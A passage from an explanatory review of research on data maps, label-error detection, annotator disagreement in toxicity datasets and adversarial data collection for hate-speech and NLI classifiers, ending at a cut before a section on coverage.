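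Drawing a map with a large model and then training the same model again for as many steps doubles the cost of training. Du and colleagues reduce this with a procedure they call FTFT, for fine-tuning by transferring training dynamics:

1. Train a small but capable reference model on the whole dataset.
2. Calculate each example's variability from that run.
3. Train the large main model on the 33% with the highest variability, saving a checkpoint at regular intervals.
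4. Stop when two further checkpoints bring no improvement on validation examples.

If one full training run of DeBERTaV3-large takes 100 units of computation, mapping the data and retraining with that model takes 200. FTFT with DeBERTaV3-small as the reference model takes 52 units, 14.5 for the map and 37.5 for the shortened main run. Its average accuracy on Adversarial NLI was 49.2%, practically the same as the 49.0% from ordinary training. With ELECTRA-base as the reference model, FTFT took 80 units and reached 50.8%. Stopping early on the full dataset took 67 units and lowered accuracy to 47.9%, so early stopping alone does not explain the savings. With DeBERTaV3-small as the reference model, FTFT therefore mainly saves computation and improves robustness little, if at all.

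The validation examples in step 4 came from Adversarial NLI, the same source as the test. Du and colleagues also used such examples to choose the number of epochs for ordinary training, and kept that number for their main mapping experiments, which gave the full-data baseline a slight advantage there. Using these examples also means that the results don't quite show how a model handles wholly unfamiliar text. A moderation team could do the same only if it already had labelled examples of the kind of comments it was worried about. Du and colleagues also ran the procedure on hate speech, training on Reddit posts.

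### A failure on question answering

Mandal (2025), in *When is dataset cartography ineffective?*, tested the method on SQuAD, where a model must mark the words in a passage that answer a question. He used ELECTRA-small both to draw the map and as the main model. He ran the out-of-distribution tests on the two versions of Adversarial SQuAD, AddSent and AddOneSent. In one example, the model was asked when the Denver Broncos won their third Super Bowl title, and it answered 1990, the year given in an added sentence for the invented "Dallas Buccaneers" winning a "Champ Bowl".

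The scores below are F1 scores, which for this task measure how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the correct answer.

| Training data | SQuAD | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 86.1 | 60.7 | 70.3 |
| Random third | 82.7 | 55.1 | 66.0 |
| Easy-to-learn third | 81.0 | 52.3 | 63.4 |
| Ambiguous third | 81.6 | 51.9 | 63.5 |
| Hard-to-learn third | 80.3 | 56.6 | 65.5 |

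(Mandal attributes the small gain from hard-to-learn examples to AddOneSent, but the captions of two of his tables appear to be swapped. The full-data scores in the table captioned AddOneSent match those he gives for AddSent elsewhere, and the reverse is also true. The columns above follow the scores.)

Training on the ambiguous third of the examples gave worse results than training on a random third on all three tests. Training on the hard-to-learn third raised F1 on AddSent by 1.4 points but lowered the share of exactly correct answers from 48.0% to 45.7%. Mandal trained each model only once, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

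These results contrast sharply with those for QNLI, although QNLI is derived from SQuAD and the misleading sentences come from the same source. There, training on the ambiguous third beat training on a random third by 5.6 points out of distribution. Mandal's explanation is that finding an exact answer is more complex than choosing between a few labels, and that SQuAD's shortcuts are harder to isolate. The choice of model is at least as plausible an explanation, since ELECTRA-small also produced a harmful map of MultiNLI. Repeating his experiment with a map from a larger model would help separate the two explanations.

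### Copying ambiguous examples or changing their order

Sar-Shalom and Schwartz tried to avoid the losses by keeping all the data and including the most ambiguous quarter three times. They did not change the number of training steps, so in the steps that would normally cover the original dataset five times, the model trains on each ambiguous example ten times and every other example about 3.3 times.

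They also changed how they calculated variability. They trained five fresh copies of the model for one epoch each, with the examples in a different order for each copy, instead of following one model for five epochs. During training, they recorded the probability each copy assigned to each example's label. No copy trains on an example twice, so earlier training on that example cannot raise the probability of its label.

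With DeBERTa-large, this improved accuracy by an average of 0.35 points in distribution and 0.95 out of distribution, over five seeds. Accuracy rose in all 14 comparisons, although two of the gains were only 0.02 and 0.03 points. Sar-Shalom and Schwartz put the probability of 14 successes by chance at 0.00006, but they treated the tests as independent, and many of the tests share a trained model. When they made the same copies using an ordinary data map, average in-distribution accuracy fell slightly and the out-of-distribution gain was only 0.4 points, so much of the benefit seems to depend on the fresh copies.

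The model trained on all of HellaSwag, a dataset about choosing the most likely continuation of a text, scored 42.7% on HellaSwag, while a model trained on a different dataset scored 68.7% on it, so something may have gone wrong in training on HellaSwag. Without the two out-of-distribution tests of HellaSwag-trained models, the average gain would be about 0.7 points.

Sar-Shalom and Schwartz did not try tripling a random quarter of the data, so their results do not show how much of the gain comes from repetition alone. *Emergent properties with repeated examples* (2024) reports that, for models learning arithmetic, choosing which examples to repeat was at best marginally better than repeating a random set. Language tasks may differ, but the finding shows why the missing comparison matters.

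Two versions that need less compute had less consistent effects. Sar-Shalom and Schwartz used DeBERTa's map to train ELECTRA-large, which improved 9 of the 14 results. They also tried a version that needs no separate map, recalculating variability during a single training run and updating the copies before each epoch. That improved 11 of the 14 results, by an average of 0.23 points in distribution and 0.38 out of distribution.

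A data map can also determine the order in which a model sees its training examples, which is called curriculum learning. Poesina, Caragea and Ionescu (2024), in *A Novel Cartography-Based Curriculum Learning Method Applied on RoNLI*, report that a curriculum based on a map improved on their best ordinary model for Romanian sentence pairs. A program labelled the 58,000 training pairs by looking for linking phrases such as "in other words", while people labelled the test pairs. Most pairs from the two rarest categories, which together make up less than 7% of the training data, fell in the hard-to-learn region. If hateful comments are similarly rare in a moderation dataset, discarding the hard-to-learn examples could remove many of the ones the classifier most needs.

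### Fine-tuning large language models

Large language models usually generate an answer instead of scoring a fixed set of labels. In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) adapted data maps to this by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities of the tokens (words or parts of words) in the correct answer. They calculated this mean after each epoch and used it to compute confidence and variability in the usual way. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on three sets of multiple-choice questions, using 1% to 75% of the training data.

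Random selection was often the best method and always competitive. Selecting by variability did consistently well with both models on one dataset, Social IQa. A score based on how much the model's gradients vary during training did better on the other two. These tests used validation questions from the same datasets, so they do not directly address the main claim for ambiguous examples, which is about unfamiliar text.

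Pandia and colleagues attribute the strength of random selection to coverage, meaning how well a subset represents the whole dataset. To measure it, they group similar texts into clusters and compare each cluster's share of the full data, P, with its share of the subset, Q:

JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = (P + Q) / 2

KL is calculated by multiplying each cluster's share in the first distribution by the logarithm of the ratio of that share to the cluster's share in the second, then adding the results. If half of a site's comments are about sport and half about politics, a subset with the same proportions has a divergence of 0, while one with 90% politics has a divergence of about 0.10. Random subsets consistently had the lowest divergence. The correlation between divergence and accuracy was between −0.71 and −0.90, but that figure pools subsets of different sizes. Larger subsets tend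 to resemble the full data more closely and produce better models, so size may account for part of the correlation. Pandia and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that coverage is the cause.

They then selected directly for coverage by taking one example from each cluster. On the multiple-choice datasets, this did about as well as random selection. Choosing the most difficult example in each cluster, measured by how low a probability the model assigned it, did not improve results further. They suggest that difficult examples may be more useful for classifiers with fixed labels, which only need to learn the boundaries between labels. If so, the older experiments may be a better guide for an ordinary moderation classifier, and this one for a language model that writes out its verdicts.

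The researchers also found that very small subsets can hurt performance when they fine-tuned OLMo 2 7B on subsets of a 50,000-example dataset covering a broad mixture of tasks. Trained on the 1% with the highest variability, about 500 examples, the model scored 7.5% on a set of reasoning problems, compared with 47.4% for a random 1%. At 5%, the high-variability subset did slightly better than the random one, scoring 49.7% against 48.8%.

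## What the hard-to-learn examples turn out to be

An example can have low confidence because its recorded label is wrong, because people disagree about the right label, or because the label is right but the text is unlike most others with that label. Deleting such examples could help in the first case and do harm in the third. Audits of general language datasets have found many wrong or ambiguous labels among the examples with the lowest confidence. But confidence alone does not distinguish the three cases. In toxicity datasets, it tends to fall as annotators disagree more.

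### Flipping labels on purpose

To test whether low confidence points to wrong labels, Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped the labels of 1% of WinoGrande's training examples, about 400, and retrained RoBERTa-large. They chose easy-to-learn examples because the original labels were unlikely to be wrong. After retraining, the flipped examples had lower confidence and, in some cases, higher variability. The researchers then trained a linear classifier to tell flipped examples from untouched ones by confidence alone, and it made no mistakes on a balanced test set of the two. A classifier that used only variability reached an F1 score of 70%.

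This is an easy test, because the model gives a flipped label on an easy example a probability close to zero. People are more likely to mislabel difficult texts, where a wrong label stands out less. Swayamdipta and colleagues therefore ran the detector on the original data as well, where it flagged 31 examples in WinoGrande and about 15,000 in SNLI. Two of them relabelled a sample of flagged and unflagged examples without seeing the recorded labels or the detector's output. In WinoGrande, 67% of the flagged examples were mislabelled or ambiguous, against 13% of the unflagged ones. In SNLI, the figures were 76% and 4%. (They describe drawing 50 examples from each group, but WinoGrande had only 31 flagged examples, so the number behind the 67% is unclear.)

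Most of the flagged examples were mislabeled or ambiguous, but the detector also missed many such examples. If 13% of WinoGrande's unflagged examples are mislabeled or ambiguous, that is more than 5,000 examples, compared with about 20 among the flagged ones. The 13% comes from a small sample, but even a true share of 5% would mean about 2,000. The detector was trained on easy examples with flipped labels, so it probably flags only examples with very low confidence, and many with doubtful labels may have middling confidence.

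About a third of the flagged examples in WinoGrande and a quarter of those in SNLI had clear and correct labels. Deleting every flagged example would remove these too. They are probably unusual, because the model would have learned typical examples.

In a preliminary experiment, Swayamdipta and colleagues removed the noise from WinoGrande and retrained. Performance changed little, which they attribute to the small amount of noise. The 31 flagged examples are less than 0.1% of the data, so the result is a poor guide to the effect of cleaning a dataset in which 5% or 10% of the labels are wrong.

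### Data maps against other error detectors

Klie, Webber and Gurevych (2022), in *Annotation Error Detection*, compared data-map confidence with 17 other ways of finding wrong labels. Three of their nine datasets are for classifying whole texts. In two of these, ATIS (questions to a travel service) and SST (sentences from film reviews), they gave about 5% of the examples a random wrong label. The third, IMDb, has 24,799 film reviews with 499 real errors that other researchers had found.

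Most of the methods in the table below rank examples from most to least suspicious, and average precision measures how close the errors are to the top. At each error, one calculates the share of entries up to and including that one that are errors, then averages these shares. If a list has two errors, in first and fourth place, its average precision is (1/1 + 2/4) / 2, or 75%. A random order scores about the dataset's error rate.

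| Method | ATIS (random errors) | SST (random errors) | IMDb (real errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-map confidence | 98 | 49 | 25 |
| Probability from a model that has not trained on the example | 87 | 27 | 28 |
| Curriculum Spotter (trains on easy examples first) | 97 | 21 | 29 |
| Leitner Spotter (repeats difficult examples more often) | 91 | 46 | 31 |
| Combined ranking from three methods | 98 | 50 | 35 |
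| Labels of the most similar texts | 13 | 11 | 5 |
| Random order (approximate) | 5 | 5 | 2 |

Data-map confidence did very well on random errors. On real errors, it was about 12 times better than a random order, but four other methods did slightly better. It takes less compute than the second method in the table, which trains ten models, each on nine-tenths of the data, so that every example gets a score from a model that has not trained on it. When Klie and colleagues instead used a single fully trained model to score its own training examples, the share of IMDb's errors in the most suspicious tenth of examples fell by 62 percentage points. A data map also comes from a single model, but it includes probabilities from early epochs, when the model has had less chance to memorise wrong labels.

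The IMDb figures may understate the performance of all the methods, because crowdworkers checked only the reviews that Confident Learning, one of the methods being compared, had flagged as suspicious. The benchmark therefore treats any error that Confident Learning missed as a correct label, and a method that finds such an error loses points.

Klie and colleagues also examined 293 corrected labels in a collection of news articles, where the task is to mark names of people, places and organisations. Some of the corrections fixed plain errors, and others fixed inconsistencies, such as labelling one sports team as a place and another as an organisation. Fewer than a quarter of the methods caught the 165 hardest cases, about three-quarters of which were inconsistencies. Among these cases, data-map confidence found 17% of the plain errors and 5% of the inconsistencies. The same problem would arise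 in moderation data if annotators called a word abusive in half of the posts that use it harmlessly. Both labels would be common, so neither would stand out as an error.

### Separating errors from legitimate disagreement

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that can show whether a method confuses errors with disagreements, which a benchmark with one correct label for each text cannot do. Four annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs from MultiNLI and wrote a one-sentence explanation for every label they chose. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the labels and explanations, including their own, without names, and judged whether each explanation made sense. The researchers count a label as an error if everyone who had chosen it rejected their own explanation in the second round.

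For one pair, annotators had to decide whether newspaper preprints can cost as much as $5, given that the price "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents". Two answered that the text leaves this open, one that it follows, and one that it is false. The last two later rejected their own explanations, so their labels count as errors, although two colleagues still found the explanation for "false" reasonable. By this rule, 129 of the 878 labels were errors, which leaves 749 valid labels, an average of 1.5 per pair.

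The researchers then ranked all 878 labels by several methods. The last column of the table shows the results of ranking by the number of annotators who had chosen a label and using the other method only to break ties.

| Ranking by | Average precision (%) | Errors in the top 100 | Average precision as a tie-breaker (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7 | 15 | – |
| Data-map confidence | 22.8 | 24 | 50.4 |
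| Data-map variability | 22.3 | 23 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4 | 31.3 | 46 | 47.4 |
| Votes of 100 crowdworkers | 32.5 | 35 | 49.8 |
| Votes of the four annotators | 40.8 | 42 | – |
| Approval by the other annotators | 46.5 | 47 | 47.8 |

Data maps did only a little better than chance at finding label errors. They were at a disadvantage because the model, DistilRoBERTa, was small and had only 500 sentence pairs to learn from, while GPT-4 and the human judges could read the explanations. The four annotators' votes also had a built-in advantage. A label counted as an error only if everyone who chose it rejected it, so a label with one vote needed only one rejection, compared with four for a label that all four chose. Adding data-map confidence to the vote counts still raised average precision from 40.8% to 50.4%, the best result in the study, so confidence carried some information about errors that the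 votes did not.

Of the 100 labels that the data map ranked as most suspicious, 24 were errors, roughly half were valid labels from pairs with more than one valid answer, and the rest, between 18 and 30, were valid labels from pairs with a single valid answer. Valid labels from pairs with more than one valid answer also make up roughly half of the whole dataset, so low confidence did little to single out disagreements. An ordinary dataset would contain fewer of these labels, because the pairs in this one came from texts on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

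### Why annotators disagree about toxic posts

*A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes reducible disagreement, which shrinks when annotators get more context, time or knowledge of the subject, from irreducible disagreement, which remains because people have different views of what is toxic. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) cites a 2023 study that found such differences of opinion to be the main source of disagreement about offensive language.

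Some apparent disagreement disappears when annotators review each other's work. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, the annotators chose identical answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected their errors and marked answers that were equally right, agreement was at least 72% for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were differences of interpretation.

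Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, collected five judgements on each of 10,753 tweets about Covid-19, the US elections and Black Lives Matter. They excluded careless workers by checking their answers against tweets that experts had labelled. Even after this check, all five annotators agreed on only 42% of the tweets, and 28% split three to two. Many of the split tweets lacked context, like one whose writer wished someone had thrown "this clowns bike off the bridge". Others were rhetorical questions or expressed anger at nobody in particular.

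Leonardelli and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT on 900 tweets from each level of agreement. It scored 0.746 after training on unanimous tweets, 0.734 on four-to-one tweets and 0.639 on three-to-two tweets. They argue that the three-to-two tweets still contain a useful signal and that developers should not discard them. Their figures only weakly support keeping these tweets in the training data. Training on the unanimous and four-to-one tweets together gave 0.755, and adding the three-to-two tweets lowered this to 0.745. Their case for including more three-to-two tweets in test sets is stronger, because a classifier in use will have to label such posts whether or not it was trained on them.

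### Is the model at fault?

*Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model* (Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues, 2024) used RoBERTa-base to draw data maps of three toxicity datasets: the collection by Leonardelli and colleagues, about 45,000 posts labelled for intent to offend, and about 40,000 posts labelled as hateful, neutral or supportive. For each post, the researchers calculated the share of annotators who chose the majority label. The correlation between this share and the model's confidence was 0.44, 0.37 and 0.45 respectively.

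Squaring these correlations shows that agreement accounts for 14% to 20% of the variation in confidence. The true relationship may be stronger, because most posts in the last two datasets have only two or three annotations, which makes the measure of agreement coarse. Swayamdipta and colleagues found a similar relationship in SNLI, where variability added little information about agreement once confidence was known.

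Anand and colleagues argue that ordinary classifiers find disputed posts hard because they train on a single label per post, which leaves out the minority's votes. They therefore trained a second model, DisCo, to predict each annotator's label from the post and the annotator's identity. Overall, DisCo was also less confident on disputed posts, with correlations of 0.46, 0.44 and 0.51, and it was less confident in minority votes than in majority votes. But on posts where the ordinary model's confidence had been below 0.5, DisCo was more confident in the minority votes.

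Selecting posts this way could produce the reversal by itself. Suppose the majority called a post offensive and the ordinary model gave that label a confidence of 0.3. With two labels, it gave "not offensive" an average probability of 0.7, so it already favoured the minority's answer. A second model that learned similar patterns from the text would favour it too, even if it did not use the annotator's identity. A better test would compare DisCo with a model trained on every vote but without the annotators' identities.

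The examples that Anand and colleagues print also fit badly with their title. They include "START PUNCHING BACK !!!", recorded as offensive, and a homophobic insult recorded as supportive. The researchers say the majority labels in this group appear inaccurate and the minority labels suit the posts better. If so, the ordinary model's low confidence correctly indicated that the recorded labels were wrong, and the errors came from combining the votes into one label, since some individual votes were right.

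There is better evidence for their view in the two datasets with two labels, where DisCo confidently predicted different labels for different annotators on a notable number of disputed posts. But DisCo had trained on these posts, so it may have memorised some of the votes. Its F1 score was the same as the ordinary model's on the first dataset (0.78), lower on the second (0.78 against 0.80) and higher on the third (0.75 against 0.68). However, DisCo also had the most trouble learning individual annotators' views on the third dataset, because each annotator had labelled only about 17 posts. Modelling annotators may be useful, but these experiments do not show that it makes hard-to-learn posts easier to classify correctly.

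### What to do with a disputed post

Suppose a moderation dataset contains the post "Typical queers, late for everything". Three of five annotators called it hateful, so it is labeled hateful, but the classifier gives that label a probability of only about 0.3 throughout training. The writer could be teasing friends or insulting strangers. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) notes that annotators need to know who wrote a text when it contains a reclaimed slur.

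The team can keep the label, change it, drop the post or store the distribution of votes. If *t* is the target probability for "hateful" and *p* is the model's probability, the loss is:

loss = −[t × ln p + (1 − t) × ln(1 − p)]

Training changes the raw score for "hateful" in proportion to t − p. With *p* at 0.3, the choices have these effects:

| Choice | Target *t* | Loss | t − p |
|---|---|---|---|
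| Keep "hateful" | 1 | 1.20 | +0.7 |
| Relabel as "not hateful" | 0 | 0.36 | −0.3 |
| Store the votes | 0.6 | 0.87 | +0.3 |
| Drop the post | – | – | 0 |

Training on the majority label pushes the score up more than twice as strongly as training on the votes, even though the majority would have flipped if one annotator had changed their mind. If 60% of all possible annotators would call the post hateful, a random group of five would still produce a "not hateful" majority 32% of the time.

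Before choosing, the team should find out what the annotators lacked. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) distinguishes incomplete instructions from text that contains too little information. If the site's policy does not cover reclaimed slurs, the team needs to amend it and review every similar post, since correcting one label would leave the data inconsistent. If the annotators saw the post without its thread, the team can show them the thread and ask them to label the post again.

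Relabelling is justified if reviewers who know the policy and the context, but not the recorded label, agree that the post is harmless. The classifier's low confidence is a reason to ask them, but it cannot replace their judgement. A classifier that treats "queer" as a sign of abuse would have low confidence in the correct labels of harmless posts containing the word, and automatic relabelling would make those labels wrong. If the reviewers confirm that the post is hateful, the team should keep the label and look for more posts like it, because the model has probably had too few to learn from.

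Dropping the post makes sense if nobody could settle the label even with the available context. The team should also retrain without all such posts and compare the resulting classifier with one trained after dropping the same number of posts at random. The comparison needs test posts by and about gay people, since overall accuracy can hide errors on them. The test set should also include some posts similar to the dropped ones, because the classifier will still have to score such posts later.

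Storing the votes is appropriate when informed annotators still disagree after reviewing their own answers. Estimating a proportion well takes more than five votes, and they must come from suitable people. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which amateurs were more likely than experts to label posts as hate speech, and other work in which judgements varied with nationality. Klie and colleagues list training on distributions of votes as one option for ambiguous examples, but they did not test it. The site would still need a rule for a post that 60% of annotators consider hateful, such as sending it to a moderator.

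## How adversarial examples are collected in rounds

Adversarial data collection can fill gaps that a data map cannot, because people write new examples while testing the classifier. They usually work in rounds:

1. Engineers train a classifier, the target model, on the data they have.
2. An annotator writes a text, gives it a label and sees the target model's prediction within seconds. If the model gets it right, the annotator can reword the text or try something else.
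3. Other people check the label.
4. The engineers divide the new entries into training and test sets, then retrain the classifier on the old and new training data together.
5. The retrained classifier becomes the target model for the next round.

The check in step 3 keeps wrong labels out of the training data. Suppose an annotator labels "That's just what you'd expect from them" as hateful, and the model classifies it as harmless. The annotator may have imagined a context that the text doesn't supply. If the checkers find no attack on any group, the model's label was correct, and training on the annotator's label would make the model worse.

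### Crowdworkers against a toxicity classifier

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues used this procedure to collect offensive messages in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019). They fine-tuned BERT on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Crowdworkers then tried to write messages that the model marked as safe but that would be unacceptable in a friendly conversation with a stranger. Each worker could earn up to five points, with two tries for each point. From the second round, a message had to fool both the original model and the latest one. The researchers collected 1,000 successful messages in each of three rounds.

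The workers' average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 and then 1.6. Both models classified all the messages submitted in round 3, and the original model marked about 83% of them as safe, compared with about 19% for the retrained model. Most of the fall in scores therefore came from the retraining rather than from workers becoming tired or less inventive.

The workers also changed how they wrote. Profanity appeared in 18% of the offensive messages that other workers wrote with no model to beat, compared with 2.6% in the first adversarial round and 1.2% in the third. The share of messages containing "not" rose from 5.8% to 9.8% over the same rounds.

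Retraining lowered the classifier's F1 for offensive comments from 83.3 to 78.0 on the ordinary comments in the original Wikipedia test set. Recall rose from 81.5% to 86.1%, but precision fell from 85.3% to 71.4% because the classifier flagged more harmless comments. This probably happened because the workers wrote only offensive messages. The harmless training examples came from an existing collection of friendly chat, and nobody looked for harmless messages that the model wrongly flagged.

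Dinan and colleagues then had workers write the next line of a conversation instead of a single message. A line such as "Yes, you should definitely do it!" is harmless by itself but not as a reply to someone asking whether to hurt themselves. The average score against the best model from the earlier rounds went back up to 2.89.

### Adversarial NLI and Dynabench

For *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) collected sentence pairs in a similar way, but they told each crowdworker which label to aim for. The worker received a passage and a label such as "contradiction", then wrote a sentence with that relation to the passage. The worker saw the model's probability for each label and could try up to five times in the first round and up to ten in later rounds. Two other people checked each sentence that fooled the model, and a third settled disagreements.

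Nie and colleagues trained several RoBERTa models with different seeds for rounds 2 and 3 and picked one at random for each attempt, to stop workers from learning the quirks of one model. They also used some workers' sentences only for testing, so that a model could not do well by recognising a writer's style.

They report two error rates:

model error rate = entries the model misclassifies / all entries

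verified model error rate = misclassified entries whose labels the checkers confirm / all entries

The unverified error rate was 29.7%, 16.6% and 17.5% over the three rounds, and the verified rate was 18.3%, 8.1% and 8.6%. Checkers confirmed only about half of the apparent errors in the second and third rounds, so an unverified rate can make a model look about twice as easy to fool as it is.

The small rise in round 3 coincided with a change in the passages. Earlier rounds used only Wikipedia, while round 3 added news, fiction, court transcripts and other sources. On the Wikipedia passages in round 3, the verified error rate fell to 6.9%. The error rate thus depends on the passages annotators are given as well as on the model.

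*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) is an open-source web platform for this kind of work, and hate speech was one of its first four tasks. Annotators see the model's probabilities and can inspect which words contributed most to its prediction. Kiela and colleagues warn that invented text may differ from natural text, and that annotators may focus so much on the current model's weaknesses that later models lose abilities earlier ones had. They recommend adding ordinary data to the training set and testing on every earlier round. The method also costs more, at about $1.00 to write and check an Adversarial NLI example, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MultiNLI.

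Setting up a new task on Dynabench originally took months of programming. *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) reduced this to writing a short configuration file. By then, Dynabench had 24 tasks and about 559,000 examples from roughly 5,600 crowdworkers. Researchers also used the platform for a German hate speech dataset published in 2024.

### Building DynaHate

Vidgen and colleagues collected DynaHate in four rounds on Dynabench between September 2020 and January 2021. They started with a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on 468,928 entries from 11 English datasets, 22% of them hateful or toxic. They hired and trained 20 annotators and met with them daily. Ten worked for 12 weeks, and ten joined for the last four. Unlike the crowdworkers in the 2019 toxicity study, the annotators wrote both hateful and harmless texts.

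| Round | Entries | Hateful | Annotators' task | Model error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,157 | 65% | Write anything that might fool the model | 54.7% |
| 2 | 9,996 | 50% | Follow hints about likely weaknesses; write contrast pairs | 34.3% |
| 3 | 9,950 | 50% | Adapt real hateful content; write contrast pairs | 27.8% |
| 4 | 10,152 | 50% | As in round 3, with one assigned target group each | 27.7% |

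The hints in round 2 described 10 ways of writing hateful text that a model might miss and 12 ways of writing harmless text that it might flag. One hint was to phrase hate as a rhetorical question, and another was to insult an object or an institution instead of a group.

Some annotators filled in templates such as "[group] are [insult]", changing only the group. Templates helped them cover many groups and raised their success rate by letting them exploit the same weakness in the model repeatedly. But a model can learn one sentence pattern quickly without improving on other sentences, so Vidgen and colleagues banned templates after round 2. They also told annotators to be more realistic, because some had written implausible sentences to fit their hints. From round 3, annotators looked for real hateful content online and had to make at least one substantial change before entering it.

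In round 1, one other annotator checked each entry. Experts reviewed the 1,011 entries marked incorrect and removed 385. In later rounds, three to five annotators checked each original entry that had fooled the model, and one checked each edited copy.

### Contrast pairs

From round 2 onward, half of the entries were edited copies of the other half. An annotator changed an entry just enough to reverse its correct label, for instance by turning a complaint about living near gay people into "It's wonderful having gay people round here". Annotators also negated attacks, quoted them to comment on them, or replaced the targeted group with something like "the local council". They wrote these copies without seeing the model's predictions.

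Contrast pairs can weaken a shortcut by making a word equally common under both labels. Suppose 100 entries mention Muslims, and 80 of them are hateful. A model that treats "Muslims" as a sign of hate will be right on 80% of them. If annotators write a second version of each entry that keeps the word but has the opposite label, the resulting 200 entries will include 100 hateful and 100 harmless ones, and the word alone will no longer help the model predict the label.

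But the type of edit matters. If annotators make 40 of the hateful entries harmless by replacing "Muslims" with "the local council", only 60 harmless entries will contain the word, compared with 100 hateful ones, so 62.5% of the entries containing it will still be hateful.

### Retraining and testing

Each round added only about 8,000 to 9,000 training entries to a starting collection of nearly half a million. Vidgen and colleagues therefore upsampled the new entries, which means including multiple copies of them in the training data. They tried several multiples and chose the one that worked best on validation data. The second target model's training data included five copies of round 1. The third model's data added 100 copies of round 2, and the fourth's added a single copy of round 3. By these numbers, copies of round 2 made up about 60% of the fourth model's training examples, and round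 3 less than 1%.

A tenth of each round became a test set. About half of each test set came from annotators whose work was not in the training data. Vidgen and colleagues started doing this after they held out some annotators' entries in round 2 and saw performance drop substantially, which suggests the model had been relying on individual writing habits.

The table gives macro F1, averaged over five training runs. No target model trained on round 4, because the project ended there.

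| Model | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | Round 4 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First target model | 44.8 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 60.9 |
| Second target model | 90.2 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
| Third target model | 91.4 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
| Fourth target model | 92.0 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |
| Trained on round 2 alone | 80.7 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.9 |
| Trained on round 3 alone | 72.7 | 78.6 | 74.1 | 73.2 |
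| Trained on round 4 alone | 72.3 | 76.8 | 77.2 | 69.6 |

The improvement was large, and most of it came from round 2. Training on round 1 doubled the score on the round 1 test but left the round 4 score unchanged and lowered the round 3 score. Adding round 2 then raised the round 4 score by 14 points. That round introduced the hints, the contrast pairs and the heavy upsampling all at once, so it is unclear from the scores which helped most. Adding round 3 brought only another 1.1 points.

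A model trained only on round 2 did almost as well on the round 4 test as the fourth target model, which had trained on the starting collection and three rounds. It also scored 5.3 points higher than the model trained only on round 4, although the two training sets were nearly the same size. Scores varied by less than a point between runs, so this gap is unlikely to be due to chance. When Vidgen and colleagues added round 4 to all the earlier data without upsampling, the score on the round 4 test fell from 73.9 to 72.9. Entries in later rounds were harder to classify, but they were not better training data.

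### Which entries fooled the models

The paper contradicts itself on whether hateful or harmless entries fooled the first model more often. According to its text, 64.6% of hateful entries and 49.2% of harmless ones did so, but its table of error rates gives the two figures the other way round. The class sizes settle the matter. Round 1 had 7,197 hateful and 3,960 harmless entries, so the table's version gives:

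(0.492 × 7,197 + 0.646 × 3,960) / 11,157 = 54.7%

This matches the reported total, while the text's version would give 59.1%. The same swap occurs for round 4, but the classes were equal in size, so both versions give the same total. The rates for the separate types of hate in that round average about 32%, which fits the table's 31.7% for hateful entries and not the text's 23.7%.

The first model made more errors on harmless text than on hateful text, as expected if it treated identity words and swearing as signs of hate. By round 4, the error rate on harmless entries had fallen to 23.7%. The rate on hateful entries fell less, from 49.2% to 31.7%.

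### Why the error rates fell

Vidgen and colleagues argue that the falling error rates understate the models' improvement, because the annotators were becoming more skilled. That is plausible, but other changes would have lowered the rates even if the models had stayed the same. Annotators could no longer use templates or implausible sentences that happened to fool the model, and half of them joined only near the end.

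The rates for rounds 2 to 4 also seem to include the edited copies, which annotators wrote without feedback. Weighting each round by all its entries gives the reported overall rate of 36.6%, while weighting by original entries alone would give about 40%. Round 1 had no edited copies, so part of the fall from 54.7% to 34.3% may come from including them in the later rates.

The macro F1 scores are better evidence of improvement because every model took the same tests. Even so, the later tests have less certain labels. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between annotators, fell from 0.815 in round 2 to 0.55 and 0.52 in the next two rounds. It is calculated as:

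α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

If two labels are equally common, annotators who chose at random would disagree half the time, so an alpha of 0.815 would mean that two annotators agree about 91% of the time, and an alpha of 0.52 about 76%. The reported figures also count objections that an entry was unrealistic or had the wrong type or target of hate. Agreement fell partly because annotators wrote more animosity (implicit or subtle hate), which rose from 15% of hateful entries in round 2 to 29% in round 4. Some of the fourth model's apparent errors are probably entries on which informed people disagree. Noisier labels might also explain why round 4 made poor training data, but Vidgen and colleagues did not test this.

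### The HateCheck result

Accuracy on HateCheck, a suite of short test cases for hate speech, rose from 60% for the first target model to 95% for the fourth (Kiela and colleagues report 94%). The second model got 91% of the hateful cases right but only 67% of the harmless ones, a lower share of harmless cases than the first model got right. After the later rounds, accuracy was 95% on hateful cases and 93% on harmless ones.

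The gain is real, but HateCheck was not a fully independent test. The round 2 hints covered rhetorical questions, words with spaces between the letters, harmless swearing, quotations of hate in counter-speech, and abuse of individuals or objects. HateCheck tests all of these. Some researchers worked on both projects and drew on the same earlier studies of model failures. Vidgen and colleagues acknowledge the risk and searched for duplicates, finding 21 near-identical entries. That is far too few to explain the gain, but a model can benefit from training on the same kind of sentence even when the words differ.

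The result is therefore good evidence only that annotators can correct weaknesses that researchers have already listed.

### Coverage

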